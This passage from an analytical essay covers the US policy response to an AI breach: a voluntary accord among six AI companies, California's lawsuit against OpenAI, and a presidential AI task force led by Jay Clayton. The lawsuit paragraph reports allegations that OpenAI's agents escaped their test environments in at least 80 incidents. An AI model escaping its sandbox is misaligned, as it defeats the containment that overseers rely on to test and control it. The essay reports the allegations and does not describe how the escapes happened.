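Congress had not passed such a law when six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and form a board committee. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

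The accord came very quickly, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The FAA adopted its rule on directors of safety almost two years after the last of the crashes that prompted it, and American regulators took more than five years after the worst of the financial crisis to require risk officers at large banks. But those rules were binding, while a company can leave the accord as easily as it joined. The accord could also come quickly partly because it did not have to pass a vote, go through a consultation or withstand a lawsuit.

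None of the accord's three main elements is a safety post. The European Code of Practice, published a year before the breach, does call for a separate executive to monitor risks. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing safety and a policy of outside testing, so the accord mostly confirmed its existing arrangements. The accord may still have affected the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agreements with them support its commitments under the accord. As thezvi observes, OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

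A court could require OpenAI to do more. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. A 2015 settlement with a regulator required Boeing's airliner division to name the executives responsible for meeting its commitments, and a settlement with California could include a similar term. If a settlement led OpenAI to create a senior safety post, the incidents would have caused the appointment through the lawsuit.

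### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

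Clayton's new role fails the "main duty" test, although it resembles a government safety post created after an incident. Trump told the task force to keep the United States leading the world in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. He also seems to be keeping his job as head of the intelligence agencies, whereas John Koskinen returned to government solely to deal with the Year 2000 computer problem.

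The incidents' role in Clayton's appointment is also uncertain. They had made AI a more urgent subject in Washington, and Trump presented the task force as a follow-up to the accord. But the informal job of White House "AI czar" existed before the breach. Sacks had held it at the start of Trump's second term, so Clayton's appointment partly refilled an existing role. Competition with China, which Trump and Clayton both emphasised, would have been a reason to fill it even without the breach.

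The task force fits the claim about unified command better, since several agencies are to work through one coordinator. It is a weak example so far, because Clayton's stated task is to coordinate agencies that other officials run. In that respect, his role is closer to Foch's in the week after Doullens than to those of the commanders whom the Goldwater-Nichols Act strengthened.

Clayton has worked in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution, though he also helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. His task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It could recommend that developers appoint senior safety officers, but Trump has so far resisted tighter regulation of AI.
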